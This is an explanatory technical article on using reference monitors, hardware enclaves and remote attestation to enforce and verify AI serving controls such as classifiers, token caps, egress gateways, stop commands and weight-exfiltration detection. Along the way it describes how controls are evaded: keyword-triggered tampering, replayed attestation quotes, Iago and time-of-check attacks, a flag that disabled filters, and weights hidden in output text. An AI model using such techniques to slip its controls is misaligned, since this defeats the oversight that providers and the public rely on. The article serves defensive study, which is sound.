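# Attested Reference Monitors for AI Model Serving in Hardware Enclaves

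## Reference monitors, hardware enclaves and remote attestation

A reference monitor is a component that checks every security-relevant operation of a program against a policy, and that the program cannot bypass or alter. A hardware enclave is a region of memory that the processor protects from access by anyone outside it, including the people who run the machine. Engineers developed these decades apart and for different purposes, but together they offer a way to serve an AI model under fixed rules and let an outsider check that the rules are in force. The check relies on remote attestation, in which the processor signs a statement identifying the code it loaded into the enclave.

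Suppose a company serves a language model with 70 billion parameters on eight GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in neural networks. It publishes its deployment controls, the rules for how the model may be served, which require a safety classifier to read every prompt. A customer who sends and receives only text cannot tell from the exchange whether the classifier ran, and so needs another way to check.

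Test prompts can miss selective tampering. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the intermediary services that pass requests from AI agents to model providers. In one attack it considers, the operator tampers only when a chosen keyword, tool name or request count comes up, so an auditor with a finite set of probes sees only correct behaviour. A provider could switch off a classifier for selected customers in the same way. Xie and colleagues ask whether clients can tell an operator who runs audited code from one who merely asks for trust.

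*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. If the agency publishes the model and the scoring rubric, applicants will tailor their applications to score well. If it keeps them secret, a rejected applicant has only the agency's word that the declared model evaluated the unaltered application.

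### The reference monitor

The reference monitor dates from a time when system designers distrusted a computer's users but trusted its operator. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a panel of specialists to plan the necessary research. Anderson (1972) reported the panel's findings in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The panel found that existing methods kept outsiders away well enough, but that commercial systems could not withstand a legitimate user who wrote hostile programs. Every known team of testers had broken in, and Anderson added that even a failed attempt would only have left the system's security unknown.

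The panel proposed sending every reference a program makes to data, another program or a device through one checking mechanism. The mechanism consults a table in which each row stands for a subject (a user, or a program acting for one) and each column for an object. The cell where they meet lists the permitted kinds of access, such as reading or writing. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating-system security, places the rules in the "protection system", which is separate from the reference monitor that enforces them. Even a perfect monitor will therefore enforce badly written rules.

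Anderson required the mechanism that implements a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), makes each requirement more specific. The mechanism must be protected against alteration by hand as well as by a program. The requirement that it always be invoked applies to the operating system too. It must also be small enough that someone can prove it correct.

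These requirements depend on one another. Anderson argued that if the designers exempt some programs from checking, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. The worked example is the Honeywell 635 computer with its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware had a bounds register that confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But a program that needed input or output had to call the operating system, and most of the operating system ran in a privileged state in which the hardware suspended the bounds check, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III itself would not have qualified as the monitor either. With its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse, and Anderson cited successful penetration exercises as evidence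 that it was not tamper-proof.

The example applies to AI with little change. A serving runtime is the software that loads a model's weights, takes in prompts, runs the model and returns the answers. If the runtime calls the safety classifier in one line and other code in it can skip that line, the whole runtime is part of the security apparatus and someone has to verify all of it.

Anderson also saw that a monitor would have to be fast enough to be usable. The panel thought a software monitor might be adequate for a system that only answers database queries, but that general programming would require hardware to do the checking.

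### Complete mediation and the stale permission

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, stated a closely related principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Anderson's wording covers every program, and theirs also covers every phase of operation, including start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The principle requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. It also casts doubt on the common practice of saving the result of a check to avoid repeating it. If the authority changes, the system has to update every saved result.

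Ordinary computers break this rule all the time. Bishop (2023), in *Extra Credit 1*, set students at the University of California, Davis, an exercise about a program that opens a text file for reading, turns off read permission for the file, and then tries to copy its contents to the screen. On a Unix system the copying succeeds, although an ordinary user who tries to open the file afterwards will fail. Unix checks permission once, when the program opens the file, and gives the program a file descriptor, a token that stands for the open file. Every later read relies on the token. When someone reported this behaviour to the Linux kernel mailing list as a security hole, Wagner (2009), in *Re: SECURITY PROBLEM*, replied that it was "Unix working as designed".

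There is a case for checking permission only when a program opens a file. Saltzer and Schroeder described the dilemma of an owner who withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file contains sensitive data, but cutting the user off at once may seriously damage their work. With a single check at opening, however, revoking the permission does not stop a program that has already passed the check. A serving runtime has the same gap if it compares a customer's consumption with a usage cap only when a session opens.

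The other reason for checking once is speed, because an operating system that ran its access-control code at every memory reference would be extremely slow. *Access Control*, a course chapter from the University of California, Los Angeles, describes one remedy, which is to give a process a resource of its own that it can use freely after a single decision. One of its examples is a GPU. The operating system decides whether a process may have the GPU, and the process then writes to the GPU's memory and issues instructions to it without further intervention.

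Checking only once is sound if the policy concerns which process holds the GPU. A deployment control concerns what the process does with the GPU, such as which model's weights it loads, and the operating system checks none of that after its first decision. Saltzer and Schroeder called their principles warnings rather than absolute rules. When a design violates one, the designer should look carefully at whether the violation matters, and for a GPU under deployment controls it clearly might.

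### What a hardware enclave protects, and from whom

Anderson stated explicitly that the reference monitor depends on reliable identification of users, physical protection of the machine, protected communication lines and working hardware. The Air Force could reasonably assume these things because it controlled its own premises. A customer who sends prompts to a company's servers cannot, because the company whose promise is in question controls the building, the disks and the operating system. The company can edit the monitor or start the service without it.

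A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment, is meant to take those powers away from the operator, meaning whoever runs the machine and controls its host software. The usual definition comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines an enclave as an environment that gives some assurance that unauthorized parties cannot read or alter the data in use inside it, or alter the running code. Unauthorized parties can include other applications on the machine, the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), system administrators, the service provider and the owner of the infrastructure.

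On an ordinary server, the hypervisor controls the memory of each virtual machine and can read the data in it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a common way to keep that data secret from the hypervisor. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key that the hardware generates and holds in registers that no software can access. The hypervisor still manages memory but handles only ciphertext. It can still observe the enclave's memory access pattern, which is one way information leaks.

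The Consortium expects enclaves to resist simple physical attacks, such as plugging a hostile device into a port, though it notes that protection against some threats varies considerably between chips. It treats prolonged invasive work on the chip, tampering during manufacture and denial of service as out of scope. Its stated aim is to make intrusion uneconomic, and it does not claim "absolute security". Researchers have broken several enclave designs.

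Of these exclusions, denial of service matters less here than it may seem to. An operator can always stop the service, but a stopped service doesn't break any rule about which prompts it may answer. A failure must produce no answer rather than an unchecked one. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same approach, which they called fail-safe defaults, where a system denies access unless there is a reason to grant it.

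Enclaves differ in how much they hold. A process enclave, of which Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is the standard example, holds part of one application. *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2023) calls this code a "confidential library", which runs inside the enclave and may serve an application outside it. The host operating system stays outside the enclave, on the operator's side. A confidential virtual machine holds a whole virtual machine, including its own operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

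Gloria Z points out that early SGX had little memory and needed specially written software. SGX also restricts how a monitor inside it can take control of other code. A confidential virtual machine behaves much like any other virtual machine, so a company can move an existing service into one without rewriting it. But the service's operating system moves with it and must also be sound.

Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. In describing confidential computing on its Azure cloud, Microsoft places the customer's workload and data inside the base and the elements that Azure manages outside it. Microsoft also equates a smaller base with higher security, which applies Anderson's smallness requirement to a whole platform.

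The minimum size of the trusted computing base depends on what the enclave does. Xie and colleagues built an enclave that only relays requests and answers between a client and a model provider. Its trusted path has 851 lines of code and adds about six milliseconds to each request. They also planted ten faults in the code and had two coding agents look for them. One agent found eight and the other found all ten. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well agents would audit a large program. An enclave that runs the model itself needs a much larger trusted base because, as Gloria Z observes, inference needs a GPU driver and the driver needs an operating-system kernel.

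The trusted computing base includes more than the code inside the enclave. Xie and colleagues also count the hardware platform that signs the attestation evidence and the software the client uses to check it. If that software accepts any signature, the enclave does not protect the client, however secure it is.

### One attestation, step by step

Isolation by itself tells a distant customer nothing. The operator may have an excellent enclave with the wrong program in it, or no enclave at all. Suppose then that the company with the 70-billion-parameter model puts its serving runtime and a reference monitor into a confidential virtual machine, and that a customer wants evidence of this before sending a prompt. The customer acts as the verifier, a role that an auditor, a regulator or the model's owner could equally take. In outline, the exchange goes like this:

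1. The operator loads an image containing the operating system, the serving runtime and the monitor.
2. The processor computes a cryptographic hash of what it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint, and any change to the input yields a different one. This fingerprint is the enclave's measurement.
3. The customer's software sends a nonce, a fresh random number that it will use only once.
4. The hardware produces a quote, a signed document containing the measurement and the nonce. The enclave can add a few bytes of its own, and it uses them to include the public key of its encrypted connection.
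5. The customer's software checks the signature on the quote, and then the chain of certificates that leads from the signing key back to the hardware maker.
6. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the hash it expects. If everything agrees, it sends the prompt.

Measuring takes several stages when the enclave starts a whole operating system. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describe a device in which permanent read-only code measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating-system kernel. Each stage vouches for the next. A common way to record the result is a chain of hashes. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the successive pieces of code, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end, then the record after stage k is

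mₖ = H(mₖ₋₁ ‖ H(cₖ)).

A change to any one piece alters the record at that stage and every later stage. Software that starts later can extend the record but cannot restore an earlier value, so a tampered bootloader cannot hide that it was changed.

Leaving out a check can let the operator deceive the customer. Without the certificate chain, the signature shows only that some key signed the quote, and the operator can make keys at will. Without the nonce, the operator can run the monitor briefly, save the quote and keep presenting it long after removing the monitor. Without the connection key, the operator can pass along a fresh quote from an enclave that runs the monitor while the customer's connection ends at another machine. Because the quote identifies the key, the customer can tell that the enclave is at the far end of the connection. Bicakci reduces the verifier's work to three questions,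 about the signature, the measurement and the nonce. Checking the connection key is an addition to these, and it is all but essential for a service that receives private prompts.

Birkholz and colleagues use more general terms. The enclave's side is the attester, the quote is evidence and the expected hash is a reference value. They also separate the verifier, which appraises the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result. The customer above does both jobs, but a phone app could leave the appraisal to a specialist service, which it would then have to trust.

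When every check passes, the customer has good evidence that a particular image started in a genuine enclave and that the connection ends there. But attestation, Xie and colleagues write, "proves code identity, not benignity". An image whose safety classifier has a threshold too high to flag anything will still produce a valid quote. The expected hash is therefore a reason to trust the image only if someone has read the source code and can build an image with the same hash from it. In the case of the grants agency, Bicakci likewise notes that attestation can show that the approved model and rubric processed the unaltered application, but not that the score was fair.

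The measurement describes the enclave only at launch, and it may omit settings that affect what the software does. Gloria Z adds that an attacker who later takes over the kernel could replace programs or change their configuration without changing the launch measurement.

### The monitor inside the enclave

Running the monitor inside an attested enclave helps meet some of Anderson's requirements much more than others. Tamper-proofing gains the most, because the operator can no longer edit the monitor's code or data. This supplies much of the physical protection that Anderson had to assume. In a confidential virtual machine, however, the serving runtime is inside the same boundary as the monitor that is supposed to check it, so the designer needs some further separation between the two.

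Attestation makes an audit of the monitor more useful because it lets the auditor connect the approved source code to the image on the server. Without it, the auditor cannot know whether the operator runs that code or something else. Neither the enclave nor attestation makes the monitor small or correct.

The hardware does not ensure complete mediation, the requirement that the monitor always be invoked. A confidential virtual machine could contain a carefully audited monitor and a serving runtime that never calls it, and the quote would still be valid. As Gloria Z puts it, the presence of a program does not guarantee that it will run. Complete mediation depends on how the software inside the enclave is built. The designer has to route every governed operation through the monitor without making the service unacceptably slow. Nobody can judge whether a design achieves this without a list of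 the operations that the deployment controls govern.

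## Specifying the controls and the operations they govern

AI companies already publish deployment controls. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty ways of governing a model while it serves users and found that major providers already run the underlying technology for fifteen of them. But that readiness depends on the company cooperating, and none of the twenty was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

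Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two controls that a monitor might take over. One is a set of language-model classifiers that scan inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons, and vetted customers could get exemptions from some of the classifiers. The other is a limit on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called its bandwidth limit preliminary. Because the weights are very large, a low enough limit would make it hard to copy them out before anyone noticed.

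OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports similar measures, mostly for research systems. OpenAI isolates higher-risk workloads from the internet, with barriers designed so that compromising one workload is not enough to get through. It also runs classifiers on a model's internal activity at every token, the word fragment a model produces at each step. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

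### The example service

The examples from here on use the 70-billion-parameter model introduced earlier. It stores each parameter as a 16-bit number, or two bytes, so its weights take up 140 GB. The company runs it in one confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, each of which holds about 17.5 GB of the weights if the serving runtime divides them evenly. If the GPUs together produce 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, the service sends out about 3.5 GB of text a day, a fortieth of the size of the weights.

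The company promises its customers five things:

1. Only approved weights load.
2. Every prompt and every answer passes a classifier.
3. Each customer has a daily token cap.
4. No connection leaves the virtual machine except through one gateway.
5. An authorised stop halts generation.

### From a promise to a rule

Before a monitor can enforce a rule like "every answer passes a classifier", someone must define what counts as an answer, what counts as passing, and when the monitor should step in. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proposed writing such rules as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and reads each of the program's steps just before it happens. If the automaton has a transition for that step from its current state, the program goes ahead and the automaton moves to its next state. Otherwise, the monitor halts the program.

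Schneider's simplest example forbids a program from sending messages once it has read a file. Its automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending. The authorised stop works the same way. A valid stop command moves the automaton from "running" to "stopped", where it has no transition for launching GPU work or emitting a token. GPUs partway through a step may finish it, but the monitor does not release the result.

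The token cap needs a counter as well. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an AI assistant that may transfer money up to a daily limit for each recipient. The monitor keeps a separate counter for every pair of recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if the new total stays within the limit. For the example service, let u(c, d) be the number of tokens that customer c has received on day d, and let L be the cap. Before each token the monitor checks that

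u(c, d) + 1 ≤ L,

and if so it releases the token and adds one to u(c, d). The rule depends on a clock that the operator cannot set. An operator who moves the date forward gives the customer a fresh allowance, and so does one who can reset the counter by restarting the service.

For the classifier, the rule might be that the runtime may run the main model on a prompt or release text only if the approved classifier has returned "allow" for that exact text. A monitor can enforce this rule exactly, but it cannot enforce "no harmful answers", because that depends on the classifier's judgement, which can be wrong. Ray draws the same distinction between a spending limit, which needs only arithmetic, and a ban on emailing personal information to strangers, which needs a fallible judge to decide what counts as personal.

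Realistic rule sets grow quickly. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine for AI agents whose benchmark policy has 24 rules and numerous allowlists and exempted file paths. To catch errors, the policy's author specifies a starting state and a bad state. A language model then tries to prove, in a form the proof checker Lean can verify, that no permitted sequence of actions leads from the starting state to the bad one. If the model cannot prove this, it looks for a permitted sequence that reaches the bad state. For the example service, the bad state could be that a customer has received text with no classifier verdict attached. A proof would show that the rules as written exclude this state, assuming every relevant action reaches the monitor.

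### Which operations each control has to see

That assumption takes work to satisfy. Schneider pointed out that a ban on sending messages is only as effective as its definition of "send", since some ways of sending may lie "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The table lists the main operations of a serving process and marks which controls must observe each one.

| Operation | Approved weights | Classifier | Token cap | Gateway | Stop |
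|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load weights | yes | | | | |
| Accept a prompt | | yes | yes | | |
| Launch GPU work | yes | yes | | | yes |
| Emit a token | | yes | yes | | yes |
| Call a tool | | yes | | yes | yes |
| Open a socket | | | | yes | |
| Write a file | yes | | yes | yes | |
| Change a setting | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Some of these marks are less obvious. The weights control has to cover GPU work because a program on the GPU can overwrite approved weights after they load, and file writes because a process could replace a weights file between the check and the loading. The gateway control also has to cover file writes. The operator's host supplies the virtual machine's disk, so an unencrypted file reaches the operator just as a network message would.

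A tool call sends the model's output to another program and returns text for the model to read, so the classifier has to check both. A call that was already waiting when the stop arrived may still run afterwards. The promise to halt "generation" does not specify whether a pending payment should go through, so whoever writes the rule has to decide.

Changing a setting is the only operation that all five controls must monitor, and a recent failure at Anthropic shows why. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports, based on the company's own account, that from May 2025 to April 2026 a flag meant only for internal use switched off the blocking classifiers on the platforms contractors used to give feedback on models. It also switched off the logging that would have revealed the gap. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic's later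 review found no clearly concerning misuse.

This happened without anyone tampering with a classifier. A monitor that checked prompts and answers but accepted the flag without verifying it would have let the same traffic through. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since begun to build controls that stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Exemptions can also be deliberate, as they are for Anthropic's vetted customers. It is safest to write exemptions into the policy itself and require a named authority to sign each one, so that no separate setting can override the policy.

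### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider also asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a single run of a program, knows only the steps so far, and can respond only by halting the program. The answer follows from three limits on such a monitor:

- It sees one run, so the policy must judge each run on its own, without comparing it to others.
- It cannot see the future. If it lets an unacceptable partial run continue in the hope that later steps will put things right, the program may stop before they do. The policy must therefore treat every continuation of an unacceptable partial run as unacceptable too.
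- It has to act at some definite step, so every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after a finite number of steps.

Let σ be a run, and let σ[..i] be its first i steps. Together, the three conditions mean that if σ violates the policy, then for some i, every continuation of σ[..i] also violates it. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property. Informally, it requires that some identifiable bad thing never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Any finite run can be extended to satisfy a liveness property, so a monitor never reaches a step at which it should halt the program for violating one.

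The stop is a safety property, because a token emitted after a valid stop command is a definite violation that the monitor can prevent. The other four controls are also safety properties when written as rules about individual operations. Continued service is not a safety property, because the next answer may still come however long the service has been silent. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but the seller may do nothing.

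Adding a deadline does not make a requirement to answer enforceable. "Every customer gets an answer within ten seconds" is a safety property, since it is definitely violated once ten seconds pass without an answer. But a monitor cannot prevent that violation, because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider used a similar example to show that some safety properties are unenforceable.

A monitor can enforce a deadline when it controls the action that would break it. OpenAI's 30-minute procedure relies on staff to respond, which a monitor cannot force. But a monitor with a reliable clock could refuse further GPU work for any flagged activity that staff had not cleared after 30 minutes.

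The operator controls the network, so it can keep a stop command from reaching the monitor. One remedy is to require a permit to continue. Whoever has the authority to stop the service signs a new permit for every million tokens, or every 100 seconds at the rate assumed here. If the operator blocks the permits, the service halts. The drawback is that the service also halts whenever the permit issuer's own systems fail.

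Schneider showed that several monitors of this kind working together enforce all of their policies at once, so the company can write its five controls as five small automata and place each where the relevant operations occur. But a monitor that refuses every operation satisfies any set of safety properties, so proving that the controls hold does not show customers whether the service is useful.

### Holding an action back

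Halting the whole process because one customer's answer failed a check would cut off every other customer. Companies often choose a milder response. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. If the example service did this, its list of approved weights would have to include the fallback model's weights.

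Replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one makes a monitor less disruptive, but Schneider and Ray both found that it does not widen the class of policies the monitor can enforce. A monitor that can delay actions can enforce a wider class. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can store an action while the program continues as if the action had taken effect, then release it once the whole sequence is acceptable.

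Suppose every answer must have an entry in an audit log, and the runtime sends each answer before it writes the entry. The run breaks the rule between the two steps. A monitor that can only halt the program would have to block the answer, even though the runtime was about to write the entry. An edit automaton holds the answer until the runtime writes the entry, then releases both.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, edit automata can enforce a class they named renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are acceptable, so the run may break the rule for a while as long as it keeps returning to an acceptable point. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties.

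A monitor still cannot enforce continued service. Ligatti and colleagues considered the rule that a program must eventually release every resource it opens. A program that always opens a new resource before releasing the last one can obey this rule forever without reaching a moment when it has no resources open. The rule that every prompt eventually gets an answer raises the same problem for a busy service, because some customer is always waiting.

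The technique also fails when the program cannot continue until the action takes effect outside the monitor's control. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor cannot simulate sending an email and then wait for the reply. Ray makes a similar point about a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The monitor cannot reverse a completed payment, and blocking it disrupts a customer who was about to confirm. In the example service, a monitor can usually delay an answer, but often cannot delay a tool call without changing what the program does next.

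Streaming leaves less room to delay even answers, because the customer receives the text in chunks as the model writes it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) studies a monitor that must decide on each chunk before releasing it. In one example, the rule blocks any text that contains both "color" and "shape" as whole words. When a chunk completes the pair by ending in "shape", the monitor withholds it, even though an "s" at the start of the next chunk would have turned the word into "shapes" and made the text permissible. Waiting for more text would avoid some of these mistaken blocks, but customers would wait longer.

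### Information flow and the theft of weights

Suppose the company also promises that no customer's prompts will influence another customer's answers, and customer B receives an answer that contains the word "Thursday". Whether the word reveals anything about customer A's prompt depends on whether B's answer would have been different if A had written something else. Even a complete record of the run doesn't show this. As Schneider explained, an information-flow policy concerns the whole set of possible runs, so a monitor that checks runs one at a time cannot enforce it exactly.

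A reference monitor can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the policy, such as a ban on any request reading memory that another customer's request has written. This rule also forbids harmless sharing, such as the runtime saving work by reusing intermediate results when two customers' prompts begin with the same text.

Weight theft can exploit the same gap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the server and hides the weights inside ordinary answers. Wherever several next words are plausible, the attacker picks one that encodes the next few bits of the weights. In the example service, the controls would permit every operation, because the text would pass the classifier and leave through the gateway, addressed to a customer who is under the cap.

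Their defence relies on the fact that a model's choice of words is almost reproducible. At each step the model assigns a probability pₜ to every possible next token t. In one common method, the software derives a random number gₜ for each token from a seed, and selects the token with the largest value of

log pₜ + gₜ.

With the same weights, prompt and seed, the software should choose the same token every time, except where small floating-point differences change the choice. A separate verification server repeats the calculation and estimates how likely a correct run would have been to produce each token. The server can process the finished text in parallel, so its throughput is typically three to ten times that of generation.

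Rinberg and colleagues cut the information that an attacker could smuggle out undetected to below 0.5% on a model with 30 billion parameters, slowing theft by a factor of more than 200. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-positive rate as 10⁻² in one place and 10⁻²% in another, a hundredfold difference that matters to an operator who has to investigate the alarms.

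An attacker who could use every byte of text the example service sends out would need about 40 days to extract its 140 GB model file. If the 200-fold slowdown carried over to a model of this size, which Rinberg and colleagues did not test, the theft would take about 22 years. An attacker who controlled a thousand such services could divide up the file and finish in about eight days, even at that slower rate. Each service's monitor would observe only a thousandth of the theft.

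Recomputation replaces a question about information flow with a stricter rule about a single run. Each token must be one the approved model could plausibly have produced from that run's prompt and seed. Arithmetic differences still leave a little room for hidden data. Applying the rule takes more than intercepting operations, because the verification server also needs its own copy of the weights and a record of the prompts and seeds. Customers must therefore trust another machine with their text. Attackers must also be unable to influence the seeds, or they could try different seeds until a genuine output of the approved model happened to encode the data they wanted to hide.

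## Working within SGX's limits on complete interposition

A monitor can check an operation only if it takes control before the operation happens, which is called interposition. Interposition is complete if the monitor can take control at every instruction the program executes. The deployment controls govern only some operations, so they do not strictly need complete interposition. But with it, the monitor can intervene even when a program uses an overlooked way to send a message, because the program must still execute instructions to do so.

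In *Dynamic Binary Translation for SGX Enclaves*, Cui, Shinde and colleagues present Ratel, a system that achieves complete interposition inside an SGX process enclave. They argue that five restrictions in SGX's design force a choice between intercepting everything and running fast, and Ratel gives up speed.

### Rewriting a program as it runs

Dynamic binary translation rewrites a program's machine instructions just before they run. Ratel adapts DynamoRIO, an open-source translation engine common in industry. The engine loads itself into memory and then loads the program into a separate area. It copies a short block of the program's instructions into a code cache, rewrites any that need it, and runs the copy, so the processor never runs the original code. The engine then regains control and fetches the next block.

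A rule might require every outgoing connection to go through one gateway. A program sends data over a network by making a system call, which is a request to the operating system. The engine can replace the system-call instruction with a call to its own handler, which can inspect the destination and refuse the request if it breaks the rule. The engine rewrites each block once and reuses it from the cache, but the inserted check runs every time the block does. Because the engine works on machine code, it needs no source code and also catches instructions that the program generates while running.

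DynamoRIO's designers built it for ordinary programs, which rely on the operating system for memory, threads, locks and signals. Under SGX, the operator controls the operating system, so Cui and colleagues had to rework how DynamoRIO handles all four.

### The five restrictions

An SGX enclave occupies a reserved range of addresses inside an ordinary process. Only code running in the enclave can read or write this private memory. The rest of the process's memory is public, so the host (here, the operator's operating system) can read and change it. Enclave code can use both private and public memory, but it cannot make system calls, so it must leave the enclave, have outside code make the call, and then return.

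The restrictions are these:

1. Memory is either private or public, never both. A program that saves a file normally gives the operating system the address of its data. If that address is in private memory, the host cannot read the data and the save fails.
2. The layout is fixed before the enclave starts. The developer declares how much private memory there will be, what each part is for, and whether the program may read, write or execute it. A program that loads a library partway through, or compiles code as it runs, needs to change these settings.
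3. Enclaves cannot share private memory. Two processes that coordinate through a common block of memory cannot do so from separate enclaves unless the block is public.
4. Each private address corresponds to its own physical page, a page being a small block of memory of fixed size. Ordinary programs can make one page of a file appear at two addresses, perhaps with different permissions. In an enclave this causes a memory fault.
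5. Execution re-enters only at fixed points, and in the context in which it left. The context is the content of the processor's registers, including the position of the next instruction. When an ordinary program divides by zero, the operating system can restart it in an error handler. SGX returns to the division, which fails again.

These restrictions help defend the enclave against the host. The Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)* explains that the processor keeps its own record of each private page's owner, type and permissions. The kernel therefore cannot make an enclave's read-only page writable. Fixed entry points similarly prevent the host from skipping a security check by restarting the enclave at any instruction it chooses. But the same rules obstruct programs with legitimate reasons to do these things. Mapping a file into memory, a routine operation on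 Linux, conflicts with every restriction except the one on entry points.

### One system call, step by step

Suppose the serving runtime for the 70-billion-parameter model ran in an SGX enclave under Ratel and wanted to read up to 4,096 bytes from a network connection. The call would go like this:

1. While translating the block, Ratel replaces the system-call instruction with a call to its own handler.
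2. The handler copies the arguments from private to public memory. If an argument points to a larger structure, the handler copies that too.
3. Execution leaves the enclave. The host performs the read and puts the data in a public buffer, along with a count of the bytes received.
4. Execution re-enters the enclave, and Ratel copies the buffer and the count into private memory.
5. The monitor checks the private copies, and the program continues only if they pass.

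Cui and colleagues call this the two-copy mechanism. It follows from the rule that memory is either private or public. The host can work only on public data, and the enclave can safely compute only on private data.

The checks in the last step guard against Iago attacks, in which the host returns false results. For example, the host might report that it received 10,000 bytes when the buffer holds 4,096. A runtime that accepted this count could treat the next 5,904 bytes of its own memory, which might contain another customer's text, as part of the message. The monitor can compare the count with the buffer's size and reject it.

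The monitor has to copy the count into private memory, where the host can't change it, before checking it. The host can change public memory at any time, so if the monitor checked the count there, the host could leave it at 100 during the check and raise it to 10,000 before the program used it. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

The control on approved weights has the same weakness if the monitor hashes the weights file in public memory and then loads the weights from there. The host could substitute different weights after the monitor finds the hash on the approved list but before it loads the file. To prevent this, the monitor has to copy each piece of the file into private memory and hash the copy that the model will use.

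These checks catch only results that conflict with data the enclave already holds. A false date would pass them, and Ratel leaves all timer calls to the host, so it does not provide the trustworthy clock that the daily token cap needs.

Ratel delegates 193 system calls entirely to the host, emulates six inside the enclave, and splits the work between the two for another 13. For example, when a program maps a file into memory, the host can place the file only in public memory, so Ratel copies the contents into private memory. It records the new addresses in its own map of the enclave because the host's map is untrusted, and it checks that the new layout is safe before accepting a change. Cui and colleagues leave a full set of checks on the host's results to whoever builds a secure system on top of Ratel.

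The extra copying slows programs that mainly calculate by about 10% and those that mainly move data by a factor of ten. It can also expose hidden bugs. In one experiment, one thread read a file into a buffer while another waited and then checked the buffer, without a lock to coordinate them. When the wait was one millisecond, the second thread checked too early in 1% of runs on ordinary Linux and in every run under Ratel.

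Ten programs with correct locking each ran 25 times under Ratel without a crash or a wrong answer. Ratel does not seem to create locking bugs, but it can make an existing one far more likely to cause a failure. A serving runtime with such a bug could work for years and then start to fail when run under this kind of monitor.

### Locks the host cannot open

The token cap needs a lock, which stops two threads from changing the same data at once. Without the lock, if the cap is L and two threads both find that a customer has received L − 1 tokens, each will release one more and the customer will end up with L + 1.

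The usual fast lock on Linux is the futex, a number in memory that the program's threads and the operating system can all read. A thread takes a free lock without a system call. If the lock is held, the thread asks the operating system to put it to sleep, and the operating system reads the number to decide whether the thread still needs to wait.

SGX has no suitable place to store the number that records whether the lock is free. If it were in public memory, the host could reset it to "free" while one thread was updating the token count, letting a second thread update the count at the same time. If it were in private memory, the host could not read it. Storing a copy in each place would require another trusted lock to keep the copies consistent.

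In an earlier version of their Ratel paper, Cui, Shinde and colleagues (2021) considered using a separate enclave only to manage locks. This could be secure, but every change to a lock would require a call to another enclave. Ratel instead puts the lock manager in the program's own enclave and uses spinlocks. A waiting thread checks the spinlock repeatedly instead of sleeping, so the host never has to read the lock. However, waiting threads use processor time, increasingly so as more of them compete, and only threads in the same enclave can use the locks.

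The host still decides when each thread runs. It can suspend a thread that holds a lock and leave the others waiting indefinitely. That would stop the service, but it would not let a customer exceed the cap.

### One entrance for every signal

An operating system uses signals to notify a program of events such as a division by zero. If such an event occurs while the enclave is running, the enclave has to exit. According to *AEX-NStep* (2025), the processor saves its current state and passes control to the operating system, which can then call a predefined handler in the enclave if the enclave is needed to help handle the event.

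A monitor has to control that handler. Otherwise, Cui and colleagues warn, the host can return control to the enclave in a way that bypasses the checks. For example, it might start code the engine has never rewritten.

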